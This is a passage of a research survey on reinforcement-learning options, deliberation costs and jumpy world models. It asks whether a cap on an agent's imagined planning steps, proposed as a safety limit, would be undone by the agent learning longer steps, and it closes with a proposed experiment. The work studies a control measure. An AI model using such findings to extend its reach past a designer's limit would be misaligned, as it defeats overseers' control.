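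A more recent test, Shen and Henderson's *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), used a language model. Many large models divide some of their layers into blocks of parameters called "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. If the experts do not all fit in fast memory, the computer has to keep loading new ones. Shen and Henderson treated the set of experts available at a given moment as an option and each token as one tick. They added a small controller to each layer that has experts and trained it with a deliberation cost to decide when to load a different set.

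The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and made 16 of them available at a time. The table shows the share of tokens at which the set of available experts changed, and the model's accuracy on 200 questions each from MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Price per switch | Tokens with a switch (MATH) | MATH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
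|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| 0.02 | 4.1% | 64.0% | 72.5% |
| 0.03 | 1.3% | 58.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 55.0% | 63.0% |

With a penalty of 0.02, the model kept the same set of experts for about 24 tokens on average. With a penalty of 0.04, it kept the same set for more than 80 tokens, and its answers were less accurate.

Shen and Henderson trained the model only once at each cost, and the accuracy figures have margins of error of six or seven points. They also compared the controller with the original model rather than with the same controller trained with the cost set to zero, so the cost may not explain all of the first drop. An option here determines which parameters the model can use, which is different from a course of action in the world. Still, as in Atari, a higher cost went with fewer switches and eventually with worse performance.

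### Long options without a charge

Other methods also produce long options. Sutton and colleagues had analysed a single application of their rule for ending an option early. In *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014) studied what happens when an agent applies the rule repeatedly, and added a term that favours longer options. Harb and colleagues say this term plays the same role as their own margin in the λ = 0 version. They say the same of a small constant, 0.01, that Bacon and colleagues had added to stop their Atari options from shrinking.

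The 2014 method is closer to a step cap in one respect, because Mann and colleagues used it in a planning algorithm. But their term rewards longer options directly, so the longer options it produced don't show that a limit on the number of imagined steps would have the same effect.

Harutyunyan and colleagues obtained long options without rewarding length or charging for decisions. In their method, called the termination critic, the policy inside each option still learns from reward, but its termination function learns to make the option's final state as predictable as possible. The measure of unpredictability is the entropy of the final state,

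$$H(X_f \mid o),$$

which is zero if option o always ends in the same state. If it ended in any of eight states with equal probability, the entropy would be three bits.

The agent learns a model of where each option is likely to end. Training then makes the option more likely to stop in states where it often ends and less likely to stop on the way there. Stopping after one tick is usually a poor solution because the entropy covers all the states in which the option might start, and an option that stopped so soon would end in nearly as many places as it began. To end in the same place each time, an option generally has to continue until it reaches that place.

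The researchers compared this method with the deliberation cost on a visual version of the four-room grid, where the goal moved every 20 episodes. Options trained with their method stopped in small, well-defined areas, while those trained with a deliberation cost tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. The margin, η, may explain this. If η is larger than most of the differences in value between options, nearly every update makes stopping less likely. If η is much smaller than those differences, nearly every update makes stopping more likely.

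The termination critic also learned faster than the deliberation-cost agents, although their average covered several cost settings, and badly chosen ones would have lowered it. In a separate test, the researchers planned with the trained options and measured the quality of the plans after ten rounds of computation. The termination critic's options produced clearly better plans than basic actions alone, but options trained with a deliberation cost produced only slightly better ones. So even if a deliberation cost makes options longer, they may not be good steps to plan with.

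Long options in an agent trained under a step cap might therefore come from a preference for predictable endings or a reward for length, and not from the cap. (Costs that depend on an option's duration, or on the value at stake, can change its length as well.)

### Executed decisions and imagined steps

Harb and colleagues proposed the cost partly with planning in mind. They noted that an agent that plans with options has to run a model or a simulator each time it chooses one, which takes computing time. But the agents in their experiments ran no such model, and the cost was a fixed penalty for ending an option, regardless of how much computation the next choice needed.

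The difference matters because an agent can imagine long steps and still make decisions often. Suppose it plans with four options of thirty ticks each, carries out one tick of the first, and then makes a new plan. It would stay within a cap of four imagined steps per plan, even though it made a decision at every tick. A deliberation cost would penalize each of those decisions if the agent ended its option every time, but it would not stop the agent from imagining a thousand steps before each decision.

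Option-critic agents also have a different reason to lengthen their options. A capped planner with no leaf value needs longer steps to account for distant rewards, but an option-critic agent does not, because its critic estimates all later discounted reward, whatever the length of the current option. An Atari agent with one-tick options was therefore already learning to pursue distant points. The decision cost lengthened its options but not its objective horizon. So these experiments are relevant to premise 4 of the argument, that training under the cap favours longer steps, but not to premise 5, that the agent's reach recovers.

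Even the support for premise 4 is indirect. A penalty on each decision adds η to the gradient each time the agent could end an option, so making an option even slightly longer reduces the total penalty immediately. A cap on planning steps adds no such term, so it can affect the termination function only through the rewards the capped planner later collects. Those rewards might not improve until the options are much longer.

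A price and a cap can also favour different step lengths. Take the corridor with a disturbance rate of 2 percent, remove the cap, and charge the agent η for each decision it needs to reach the larger reward. To keep things simple, suppose it owes the full amount even if a disturbance ruins the attempt. If it uses N decisions, it can expect

$$10\,(0.98)^{\,24-N} - \eta N.$$

When the deliberation cost η is below about 0.16, the agent does best to decide at every cell. Above that, a single 24-cell jump is best, until η is so high that the trip is not worth making. Six-cell steps are not best at any η, although a cap of four decisions produces them. Each additional decision protects the agent slightly more than the one before it, so if one more is worth making, so are all the rest. The corridor is only one example, but it gives another possible reason why agents trained with a deliberation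 cost went to extremes in the four-room grid.

The limit k that Harb and colleagues started from would not reproduce the hard cap either, because k limits the average number of decisions, while the cap applies to every plan. An agent in the corridor that had to average four decisions could decide at every cell in 3 attempts out of 23 and jump the whole way in the other 20. Its expected reward would be about 6.77, slightly more than the 6.68 it would get from always taking six-cell steps.

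Researchers could close some of these gaps with existing tools. Bacon and colleagues left open how an option-critic agent should choose among its options, but they mentioned a planner that uses models of the options as one possibility. Researchers could give that planner a fixed number of imagined steps, with no value estimate for the states where planning stops, and train the termination functions only on the reward the agent collects. If the options then became longer, a charge on decisions could not be the cause.

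## Which options are best when planning must end after a fixed number of iterations?

Research on planning algorithms comes closer to studying a step cap. Some researchers have fixed the number of iterations a planner may run and looked for the options that would let it finish in time. The best options depend heavily on how many different tasks the agent faces. With only one task, the best option is the complete solution, so the planner needs to imagine only a single step.

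These researchers wanted long options because long options make planning faster. Neither of the two main studies tested a limit meant to keep an agent short-sighted.

### How reward information spreads

Both studies use value iteration. This algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the value of every state, often zero, and improves the estimates in rounds called iterations. In each iteration, it recalculates the value of every state s as

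$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_o \Big[ R(s,o) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,o)\, V_i(s') \Big].$$

R(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent expects while option o runs. T(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option ends in s′, discounted for the time it takes. The maximum is over all options that can start in s, including basic actions. A backup is one such recalculation for one state.

If every option lasts one tick and the initial estimates are zero, value iteration uses the same recursion as the capped planner in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. Stopping after n iterations therefore gives each state the value that a planner limited to n imagined steps would give it.

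Suppose a robot is twelve ticks away from its charger, which is the only source of reward. After one iteration with basic actions, only the states one tick from the charger have a value above zero. Each further iteration extends this by one tick, so the robot's own state stays at zero until the twelfth iteration. If the robot also has an option that walks four ticks towards the charger, each backup can carry value back four ticks, and the robot's state gets its value in the third iteration.

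### When longer options speed up planning

In *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions*, Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015) analysed this effect in problems with too many states to list. Their algorithm backs up a sample of states and trains a function to estimate the values of the rest. Earlier researchers had found an upper bound on the reward an agent could lose by planning this way with only basic actions. Part of the loss comes from stopping after K iterations, and the bound on that part shrinks roughly in proportion to γ^K.

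The discount factor γ is part of the problem, so the planner can't change it. But Mann and colleagues noted that an option lasting several ticks can have a smaller effective discount factor. With γ = 0.99, shrinking this part of the loss to 1 percent of its starting size takes about 460 iterations. If every option lasts at least ten ticks, the effective discount factor is at most 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and 46 iterations are enough.

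The analysis covers option sets in which every option has a minimum length and sets that mix long options with basic actions. Planning converges faster when options last longer or when the initial value estimates are pessimistic (too low). Mann and Mannor (2014) had found in *Scaling Up Approximate Value Iteration with Options* that, with pessimistic estimates, options can help even if they are suboptimal and available in only a few places.

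When the planner can choose between long options and basic actions, a long option can help if the value estimates are too low, because the planner takes the higher of the two backed-up values. Suppose every estimate is 5 too low, γ is 0.99, and a ten-tick option follows the best route. A backup through the best basic action leaves the estimate 4.95 too low, while one through the option leaves it about 4.52 too low. The planner takes the option's value, which is higher and more accurate. If every estimate is instead 5 too high, the basic action leaves it 4.95 too high and the option about 4.52 too high. The planner then takes the basic action's value, so the option doesn't help.

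A capped planner with no leaf value assigns zero to whatever lies beyond its last step. If the task offers rewards to collect, zero is pessimistic and long options look attractive. If every tick carries a penalty of 1 until the job is finished, zero is optimistic. Suppose a job takes 24 ticks and the cap is four steps. A plan of four basic actions appears to incur a penalty of 4, while a plan of four six-tick options finishes the job and appears to incur 24. The planner would choose the basic actions because they push most of the penalty beyond the end of the plan. Longer options would help this agent only if it had no short ones.

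Fewer iterations do not always mean less computation. Mann and colleagues noted that a planner may have to simulate an option one basic action at a time, which takes as much computing time as simulating those actions separately. Some specialised simulators can run a long option in about the same time as a basic action. If designers limited computing time instead of imagined steps, long options would let the agent plan further ahead only if it had such a simulator or a jumpy world model, which predicts an option's outcome without simulating each action.

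### Choosing options to meet a limit

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, turned the question around and asked which options a planner should have. They let L(O) stand for the number of iterations that value iteration needs, with the option set O added to the basic actions, before the value of every state is within a small margin of its true value. They then posed two problems:

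- find the smallest set of options for which L(O) is at most ℓ;
- find a set of at most k options that makes L(O) as small as possible.

The analysis of both problems mainly covers point options, which can start in exactly one state and always end in one particular state. A point option contains only one behaviour, whereas a general option can contain several unrelated ones, such as one route in the north of a map and another in the south, which makes it hard to say how much a single option helps.

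They illustrated both problems with a small Y-shaped map. Each arm has two states, and the arms join a stem of two more states that leads to the goal. The tips of the arms are four moves from the goal, so value iteration needs four iterations with basic actions alone. The best single option runs from the top of the stem to the goal and reduces the number of iterations to three. The best pair of options, one from the inner state of each arm to the goal, reduces it to two.

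The table extends their example to every possible limit.

| Iterations allowed (ℓ) | Fewest point options needed | Length of each option, in ticks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |

As the limit gets tighter, the agent needs more options, and the longest ones get longer. With a limit of one iteration, every state more than one move from the goal needs its own option that leads all the way to the goal.

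Jinnai and colleagues also proved that in tasks with a single goal state, at least one best set of point options contains only options that end at the goal. If an option stops before the goal, extending it to the goal never slows planning. So the advantage of going all the way to the goal is not limited to the Y-shaped map.

The best single option on the map is not part of the best pair, so a designer who added options one at a time, starting with the best, would miss the best pair. In another example, planning takes four iterations without options and two with the best pair, but no single option reduces that number. An agent that learns one option at a time could also get stuck, even if longer options would eventually let it plan within the cap.

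### How hard the choice is

There is no known quick way to find the best set of options in general. Jinnai and colleagues showed this by linking the choice of options to set cover, a classic problem in computer science. The task in set cover is to decide whether k groups, chosen from several overlapping ones, are enough to include every element in a list. For example, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} together cover the numbers from 1 to 5.

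To turn this into a planning task, they gave each element its own state, three moves from the goal. The first move leads to any group that contains the element, the second to a copy of that group, and the third to the goal. They then allowed only two iterations, which is enough for the groups and their copies but one too few for the elements. An option that runs from a group straight to the goal brings every element in that group within the limit. So k options are enough exactly when k groups cover all the elements.

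Set cover is NP-hard, so finding the best options is too. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even finding a nearly smallest set is hard. When actions have certain results, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within less than a factor of about log n of the smallest, where n is the size of the problem. When results depend on chance, that factor is almost as large as n itself, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee little more than a designer would get by including every candidate option. (Both results rest on standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory.)

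For tasks without chance and with a single goal, the researchers gave an algorithm that comes close to the best possible guarantee:

1. For each pair of states, work out how soon one would reach its correct value if the agent had an option from the other to the goal.
2. For each possible starting state, list all the states that such an option would bring within the limit.
3. Use a standard approximate method for set cover to choose a small number of these lists that together include every state.
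4. Create one option for each chosen list.

On the Y-shaped map with a limit of two iterations, this algorithm finds the best pair of options. A similar algorithm handles the version of the problem where the number of options is fixed. Both take more computation than solving the original task, so the researchers proposed them as benchmarks for faster methods rather than as practical planners.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes tests of the algorithms on an 11-by-11 grid of four rooms and an open 9-by-9 grid. Checking every possible set found the best one with up to four options within ten minutes. The algorithms produced similar but slightly worse sets. In the four-room grid, the best options started near the doorways, and an older method that places options at such bottlenecks did almost as well, especially when there were few options. The best pair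 and the algorithm's pair both started in the two left-hand rooms, about ten steps from a goal in the top right corner.

Finding the smallest set of options is hard, but that gives little reassurance about step caps. An agent under a cap can use any set that lets it plan far enough ahead, even if it isn't the smallest.

### When one option is the whole solution

The first problem becomes trivial if the designer can use any option, not just point options. Jinnai and colleagues note that the best option is then the one that follows the optimal policy. Abel adds that this option can start in every state. Its model already includes all the reward on the way to the goal, so every state gets its correct value in one iteration. On the Y-shaped map, this one option replaces five point options.

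An agent with such an option could look ahead all the way to the goal even if it were limited to one imagined step, because the process that produced the option has already done the planning.

The answer is so extreme partly because long options have no disadvantages here. The policy inside an option can react to the state at every tick, which the corridor agent can't do in the middle of a jump. The planner is also given a perfect model of each option. Abel lists this among the assumptions that limit the result, along with ignoring the extra work of comparing more options in each iteration. The planner must also find the correct value of every state, so it can't settle for a smaller reward nearby, as an agent under a step cap might.

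The complete solution may not be available in practice. Abel notes that designers can rarely choose from every possible option, and suggests choosing only from those they can build with limited computing power or data.

### Many tasks, few options

An option that solves one task completely is often useless for another. Jinnai and colleagues defined a multi-task version of their problem, in which the average number of iterations must stay below a limit, and showed that it is NP-hard too. In *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, Wan and Sutton (2022) developed a method for learning options in this setting. They also allowed options other than point options, since general options can speed up planning much more.

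Their agents learn to maximise

$$J = \sum_n \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G_n - c\,\big(|\Omega(S_0)| + |\Omega(S_{t_1})| + |\Omega(S_{t_2})| + \cdots\big) \Big].$$

G_n is the total reward the agent collects in task n. S_0 is the state in which the agent makes its first choice, and S_{t_1}, S_{t_2} and so on are the later states in which it chooses. |Ω(s)| is the number of options it considers in state s. The agent loses c for every option it considers each time it chooses, so it loses less by choosing less often and by considering fewer options. With one task and every option available in every state, this reduces to the deliberation cost.

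With four basic moves, two learned options and c = 0.2, each choice adds a penalty of 1.2. If each move also adds a penalty of 1, a ten-move walk made of basic moves has a total penalty of 22, and the same walk made of two options has a total penalty of 12.4.

Wan and Sutton wanted to reduce the number of planning iterations, but the penalty applies to the choices the agent actually makes. When options have deterministic outcomes and the initial value estimates are pessimistic, the number of choices needed to reach the goal from a state equals the number of iterations needed to compute that state's correct value. Each iteration extends the correct values back by one more option, so a state three options from the goal gets its correct value in the third iteration.

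When an option's outcome is random, value iteration can need more iterations than the average number of options the agent takes. In one of the paper's examples, the first option leads to either of two states with equal probability. The agent needs either two or three options in total, an average of 2.5, but value iteration needs three iterations because it has to cover the longer route.

Wan and Sutton used the number of options executed as a substitute for the number of planning iterations because agents can learn to execute fewer options from experience, without a model. Rerunning value iteration every time the options changed would have been slow and wouldn't have shown how to improve them.

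Their method is therefore more closely connected to step caps than earlier work on deliberation cost is. If an agent in a predictable environment carries out every option in its plan to the end, making fewer choices also means it has to imagine fewer steps. This does not hold if the agent makes a new plan at every tick.

### Where shared options stop

Wan and Sutton point out that with only one task, the best strategy is to learn an option that solves all of it and always choose that option, so the agent makes one choice per episode. When there are more tasks than options, the best options are the parts that several solutions share.

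One example has two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in the left room, and each of four tasks has its goal somewhere in the right room. The best option takes the agent through the hallway and stops in the first cell beyond it, where the solutions to the four tasks diverge. If the option stopped in the hallway, the agent would need an extra choice in all four tasks. If it continued further into the room, it would take the agent the wrong way in some tasks. This option is best as long as the penalty for considering options is small compared with the penalty for a move.

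The researchers tested the method on a four-room grid where each task has a different goal cell. The agents trained on 20 tasks and had two adjustable options as well as the four basic moves. Every move carried a penalty of 1, and c was 0.2. After training, the researchers fixed the options, let the agents learn models of them, and ran value iteration on 16 new tasks until the average error in the state values fell below 0.1.

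One learned option moved clockwise through the rooms and the other anticlockwise. Both stopped at the entrances to rooms, much like two options that the researchers had designed by hand. The learned options sometimes took a detour past the edges and corners of a room, because many of the training goals were there. They scored slightly better than the hand-designed options on the training tasks. In the best runs, planning on the new tasks took as many basic operations with the learned options as with the hand-designed ones. Across all runs, those with higher training scores usually needed less computation on the new tasks.

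Adding options helped only when the agents also learned which ones to ignore in each state. When they considered every option in every state, increasing the number of adjustable options from two to eight changed the best average score from −13.33 to −13.39. When they learned which to ignore, the same increase improved the score from −13.15 to −12.21. A step cap does not penalize comparing more options, so it would not discourage an agent with enough memory from keeping a separate complete solution for every task.

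### Narrow and general agents

These results suggest that a cap on planning iterations strongly pushes a narrow agent towards long options. If the agent always does the same job and its options can take any form, the best option covers the whole job. As in the corridor, lowering the cap would not shorten the agent's reach.

Training may not find that option, however. *Dynamic Option Creation in Option-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Melchiades, Ramos and da Silva, 2025) extends Wan and Sutton's algorithm so that it adds options during training when the agent's results remain inconsistent. In one sample task with a single goal, the agent ended up with one option for getting to the right room and another for reaching the goal inside it, and did not merge the two into a complete solution. The method encourages this kind of division because it directs each new option to places that the existing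 ones cover badly.

A step cap should limit a general agent more than a single-task agent, provided that the general agent has far more tasks than options. In the two-room example, a general agent with a cap of four steps could use one step on an option that takes it through the hallway and three on basic moves in the next room. It could not then reach goals more than three moves from where the option ends. An agent with only one of those goals as its task could learn an option that goes directly to it.

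But the shared parts of many tasks can be long. An agent that needs money for many different tasks could learn a single option for the whole process of getting it, and an objective that rewards reuse across tasks would favour that option. Neither study included such tasks.

The case for shorter options in general agents also depends on a detail of Wan and Sutton's design. Their agent can use its current task to choose an option, but the option's policy depends only on the state, so the option must behave the same way in every task. If the policy also depended on the task, one option could head for a different goal in each. The best option would then again be a complete solution, however many tasks the agent had.

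## Do learned world models take longer jumps when imagined steps are scarce?

Jumpy world models allow long imagined steps, so they are a natural place to look for agents that take longer steps when the number of steps is capped. In nearly all the systems built so far, however, researchers set the jump length.

Researchers had two main reasons for wanting long jumps. First, steps are scarce because a planner only has time for a limited number of predictions. Second, errors build up whenever a model predicts from its own predictions, which would favour long jumps even if steps were unlimited.

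### How a model learns to jump

The simplest way to train a jumpy model uses recordings of an agent's behaviour. Researchers pick a time t and a later time t + k, then train the model to predict the state at t + k from the state at t and a description of what the agent did in between. The description can be a list of actions, a short code for a type of behaviour, or the policy the agent was following.

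Designers can fix the jump length k before training. If the model has learned jumps of many lengths, a planner can choose among them at run time, or the agent can learn which length to use. A planner that searched over jump lengths could take longer steps under a cap without further training. The argument about step caps is mainly about agents that learn the length.

### From fixed jumps to variable ones

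In *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*, Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues (2018) trained a model on pairs of moments separated by a random gap, drawn from a range set in advance. Earlier researchers had built models with one fixed jump size by keeping only one in every few frames of their data, which discarded the information in the others.

Gregor and colleagues gave the example of planning a trip abroad, which involves choosing a destination, buying a ticket and packing, not making second-by-second decisions. They also had reasons for jumping ahead that were unrelated to planning. Distant states can provide a stronger training signal than the tiny changes between neighbouring frames, and a model shouldn't depend on an arbitrary frame rate. Jumping also saves computation on stretches that are easy to predict, or that are complicated but don't affect what happens later.

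*Adaptive Skip Intervals* (2018) describes a model that learns how far ahead to jump. It starts from the idea that at each moment some intervals are much easier to predict across than others, and the model learns to use those. For instance, a model of a ball rolling across a table might jump straight to the moment the ball reaches the edge. The jump lengths are learned from predictability, so the reason for jumping would be the same even with no limit on the number of predictions. The termination critic's long options had a similar cause.

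In *Leveraging Jumpy Models for Planning and Fast Learning in Robotic Domains*, Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2023) noted that planners with one-tick models typically look fewer than ten ticks ahead, to save computation and to avoid large accumulated errors. To plan past this limit, they trained a model to predict ten ticks ahead in one jump, so a plan of three jumps covered 30 ticks.

The researchers compared the jumpy planner with a one-tick planner on a simulated robot arm with coloured blocks. When the task was to hold the red block over the green one, the jumpy planner averaged 266 and the one-tick planner averaged 85. When the arm only had to reach the green block, the one-tick planner did better, with 376 against 241. The researchers suggested that simple tasks like this don't need much planning ahead.

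Here, people lengthened an agent's steps because they couldn't usefully give it more steps. But the designers chose the length, and Zhang and colleagues left jumps of varying length to future work. Their scores also don't show how much of the benefit came from looking further ahead and how much from chaining fewer predictions.

### Chaining policies into plans

The model that Farebrother and colleagues built, which takes the length of the jump as an input, is easiest to understand by imagining a clock that stops at random. At each tick it keeps running with probability β, and the model has to generate the state the agent will be in when the clock stops. It is given the agent's current state, its next action and the policy it will follow. On average, the clock stops after

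$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

ticks, so β = 0.98 gives a jump of about 50 ticks and β = 0.99 gives one of about 100. Individual jumps vary a lot. At β = 0.98, about 18 percent end within ten ticks and about 13 percent last more than a hundred.

The model can learn long jumps from recordings of single ticks. A jump either ends at the next tick or continues, and if it continues, the model can train on its own prediction from the next state. This feeds the model's errors back into its training and makes long jumps hard to learn.

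The researchers therefore added a consistency objective, which trains long jumps to agree with shorter ones. Suppose the model can already make 10-tick jumps and is learning to make 100-tick jumps. In 1 percent of cases, its training target is the next recorded state. In 9.9 percent, the target is the end of a 10-tick jump from that state. In the remaining 89.1 percent, the target is the end of a 100-tick jump that starts where such a 10-tick jump ends.

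With some policies in the largest maze they tested, this reduced the error of long-range predictions by 28 percent. Planning success improved by only about 5 percent on average. The researchers explained that their planner used moderate jumps, which the model already predicted accurately enough.

A plan is a sequence of trained policies, each heading for a different subgoal. The agent follows one policy for a random time and then switches to the next. To evaluate a plan, the planner makes one jump per policy and takes a weighted sum of the rewards at the predicted states. Suppose the overall discount factor is 0.99, the first jump averages 20 ticks, and the second policy runs until the end of the episode. If the jumps end in states S₁ and S₂, the estimated value of the plan is

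$$100\,\big[\,0.2\,r(S_1) + 0.8\,r(S_2)\,\big],$$

averaged over many samples. The second state has more weight because the second policy accounts for most of the discounted future. In principle, this final jump does much the same job as a leaf value, since it accounts for reward long after the last switch. (In the tests, the last jump averaged between 25 and 200 ticks, depending on the task and the policies.)

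The tasks were to steer a simulated four-legged robot through mazes and to move up to four cubes with a robot arm. Planning often helped a lot. For example, it raised the success rate of policies that imitate recorded behaviour from 9 percent to 92 percent with three cubes.

On the longer tasks, the jumpy planner's average relative improvement over planning with basic actions was about 200 percent, equivalent to raising a success rate from 20 percent to 60 percent. It also beat a planner that committed to a single policy for the rest of the episode, by 89 percent. One very long jump was therefore worse than a chain of moderate ones, presumably because no single policy could fully solve the harder tasks.

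The 200 percent figure is weaker evidence about step caps than it might seem. The planner with basic actions counted only the rewards within its plan, with no leaf value to estimate later rewards, and the researchers did not report how many actions it imagined. A short plan would have left out distant goals, and errors could have built up over the many steps of a long one.

The researchers also set every jump length by hand. In the mazes, most of the agents planned five jumps averaging 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 ticks, for an average reach of about 500. Agents with another type of policy planned 24 jumps of 25 ticks each, for a reach of about 600. In most of the cube tasks, the researchers added one 20-tick jump for each additional cube instead of making the jumps longer. A cap on the number of steps would have prevented them from adding jumps.

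These agents also made a new plan at every tick, even though each plan covered hundreds of ticks. Replanning at every tick worked about 20 percent better on average than replanning every five. An agent can therefore imagine very long steps while still making decisions at every tick.

Farebrother and colleagues suggested that future agents could learn when to switch policies, depending on the state. That would make step length trainable, one of the two conditions for a cap on planning steps to affect it.

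### Splitting a plan into chunks

Du and colleagues waited until planning to choose the jump lengths. Their schedules split each 25-tick plan, made of five blocks of actions, into chunks, and the planner calls the model once per chunk. They tried three kinds:

- A fixed schedule uses the same chunk length throughout, except for whatever is left over at the end. With three-block chunks, the plan splits into three blocks and then two.
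- A random schedule draws each chunk length at random.
- A long-to-short schedule favours long chunks early in the plan and short ones near the end, where details matter more.

The table shows success rates averaged over goals 25, 50, 75 and 100 ticks away. The tasks were to push a T-shaped block into position, move a cube with a robot arm, and find the way through a door into another room. The averages and numbers of calls are calculated from the published scores and schedules.

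| Schedule | Model calls per plan | T-shaped block | Cube | Two rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, one block at a time | 5 | 39.0% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| Fixed, three blocks | 2 | 36.0% | 54.0% | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| Fixed, five blocks | 1 | 41.5% | 52.5% | 70.5% | 54.8% |
| Random, up to five blocks | About 2 | 38.5% | 58.0% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Long-to-short, up to three blocks | 2 to 5 | 46.5% | 53.0% | 72.5% | 57.3% |
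| Long-to-short, up to five blocks | 1 to 5 | 36.0% | 50.5% | 77.0% | 54.5% |

Du and colleagues reported an average improvement of 13 percent over the earlier model when they used the best schedule for each task and distance. The best single schedule improved the average by about nine percentage points.

Among the schedules for the new model, making fewer calls did not clearly increase success. Planning with one call gave almost the same average as planning with two, and the schedule with the best average always made at least two.

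The new model's advantage over the earlier one may come from how it represents its observations rather than from jumping. Its training changed those representations too, and simple tests could read the angle of the T-shaped object from them more accurately. Running the new model one block at a time would have helped separate the two effects, but Du and colleagues reported no such result.

This experiment did not make steps scarce. The planner could always use up to five calls, enough to cover its 25 ticks one block at a time. The schedules also did not depend on predicted reward, so the planner could not detect any benefit from longer chunks.

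### Errors build up, and short plans miss distant goals

The corridor with two rewards shows how compounding errors alone could lead to long jumps. Suppose there is no cap and there are no disturbances, but each prediction has only a 95 percent chance of being good enough to plan with. The larger reward is 24 cells away. A plan made of 24 one-cell predictions is sound about 29 percent of the time, a plan of four six-cell jumps about 81 percent, and a single jump 95 percent. (This assumes that a long jump is no more likely to fail than a short one, which is generous to long jumps.)

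An agent trained in this corridor would learn long jumps even with no limit on steps. A cap of eight steps would not change its behaviour, because it would already be using fewer. Long jumps that come from compounding errors should therefore appear with or without a cap, while the length of jumps that come from scarce steps should change with the cap.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested whether short plans are a problem even without prediction errors. They replaced a learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly. Their planner controlled a simulated robot arm. It simulated plans of five control steps, with two basic actions per step, and chose the plan that came closest to a target state.

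With perfect predictions from the simulator, the planner succeeded 92 percent of the time when the target was five control steps away and 41 percent of the time when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40 percent of the time at twenty steps. The drop at long range therefore came mainly from the short plans rather than prediction errors.

Making the predictor 81 times larger did not increase the distance at which it could guide the planner. But for distant goals, imagining steps all the way to the goal raised success from 23 to 47 percent, even though errors had more steps in which to build up. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised success to 76 percent.

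This supports the idea that outcomes beyond the end of a short plan can matter a great deal. If each of the planner's five steps could have covered four control steps, the plan could have reached the target twenty control steps away. But Alrasheed and colleagues kept the length of each step fixed, so the agent could not respond to this incentive to take longer steps.

Another remedy is to score plans differently. The planner failed partly because it scored plans by how close they came to the target, and the right first move can take a robot further away. For example, the arm may have to move around an object before grasping it. Alrasheed and colleagues suggested a score that measures progress towards the goal instead. A leaf value, which estimates the value of a plan's final state, can do this. According to *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), TD-MPC2 already combines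 short imagined plans with a learned estimate of this kind.

### An agent that learns its own jump lengths

*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. It extends MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to search a tree of possible futures. The search runs for a fixed number of rounds, called simulations. In each one, the agent follows the tree to its edge, uses the model to add a new state, and updates the rest of the tree with a learned estimate of that state's value.

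OptionZero can also add a whole sequence of actions to the tree in a single jump. At each state, it considers the sequence of actions it would most probably take and keeps extending it as long as

$$P(a_1)\times P(a_2)\times\cdots\times P(a_l) > 0.5,$$

up to a maximum length. If the agent gives each of its preferred actions a probability of 0.8, the sequence lasts three ticks, because 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. If it gives each one a probability of 0.9, the sequence can last six.

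On 26 Atari games, OptionZero's average score was 1,054 percent of human level with a maximum length of three and 1,026 percent with a maximum of six, compared with 923 percent for MuZero. Huang and colleagues say their changes let the search go deeper with the same number of simulations, which is how longer steps would help an agent whose simulations are limited.

OptionZero is still not a direct test, for three reasons. First, the length of a jump depends on how sure the agent is of its next actions, and this rule would give the same lengths if simulations were unlimited. The number of simulations may affect length indirectly, because the search influences what the agent learns to do, but the direction is hard to predict. Second, a step cap limits every course of action, but OptionZero's limit applies to the whole search, so the agent can follow one course a long way by neglecting the others.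 Third, the learned value estimates reduce the need to look far ahead.

*TempoRL* (2021) presents an agent that learns how long to repeat each action so that it makes as few decisions as possible. This comes closer to rewarding longer steps directly, but it reduces the number of decisions the agent makes while acting, not the number of steps it imagines.

The table compares the planning systems by how they set the length of a step and how they limit predictions.

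| System | What sets the length of a step | Limit on predictions | Does the limit affect how length is learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Designers, at ten ticks | Fixed number of jumps per plan | No, length is fixed |
| Farebrother and colleagues | Designers, for each task | Fixed number of jumps per plan | No, length is fixed |
| Du and colleagues | A schedule, at run time | At most five per plan | No, training draws lengths at random |
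| Alrasheed and colleagues | Designers, at one control step | Five per plan in most tests | No, length is fixed |
| Huang and colleagues | The agent's confidence in its actions | Fixed number of simulations | Indirectly at most |

### The missing experiment

A further, limited search of preprints found no experiment that varies a cap on imagined steps and measures the length of an agent's learned jumps. Researchers could build one mostly from existing parts.

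Researchers could start with a model that accepts jumps of any length, like Farebrother and colleagues', and add a small network that learns when to end each jump. The planner would chain at most N jumps, carry out one tick of the plan and plan again. Every agent would then decide at every tick, so none could gain by making fewer decisions. The small network would learn only from the reward the agent collects. The model would train equally on all jump lengths, so the cap of N jumps couldn't affect which jumps it predicts well.

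The task should offer rewards at many distances, so that the agent can find longer steps gradually.

The researchers would then train separate agents with caps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and others with no cap. For each agent, they would measure the average length of a jump, d, and the plan's reach, which is N × d if the plan uses all its steps. If length changes with the cap roughly as

$$d \propto N^{-b}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \text{reach} \propto N^{\,1-b}.$$

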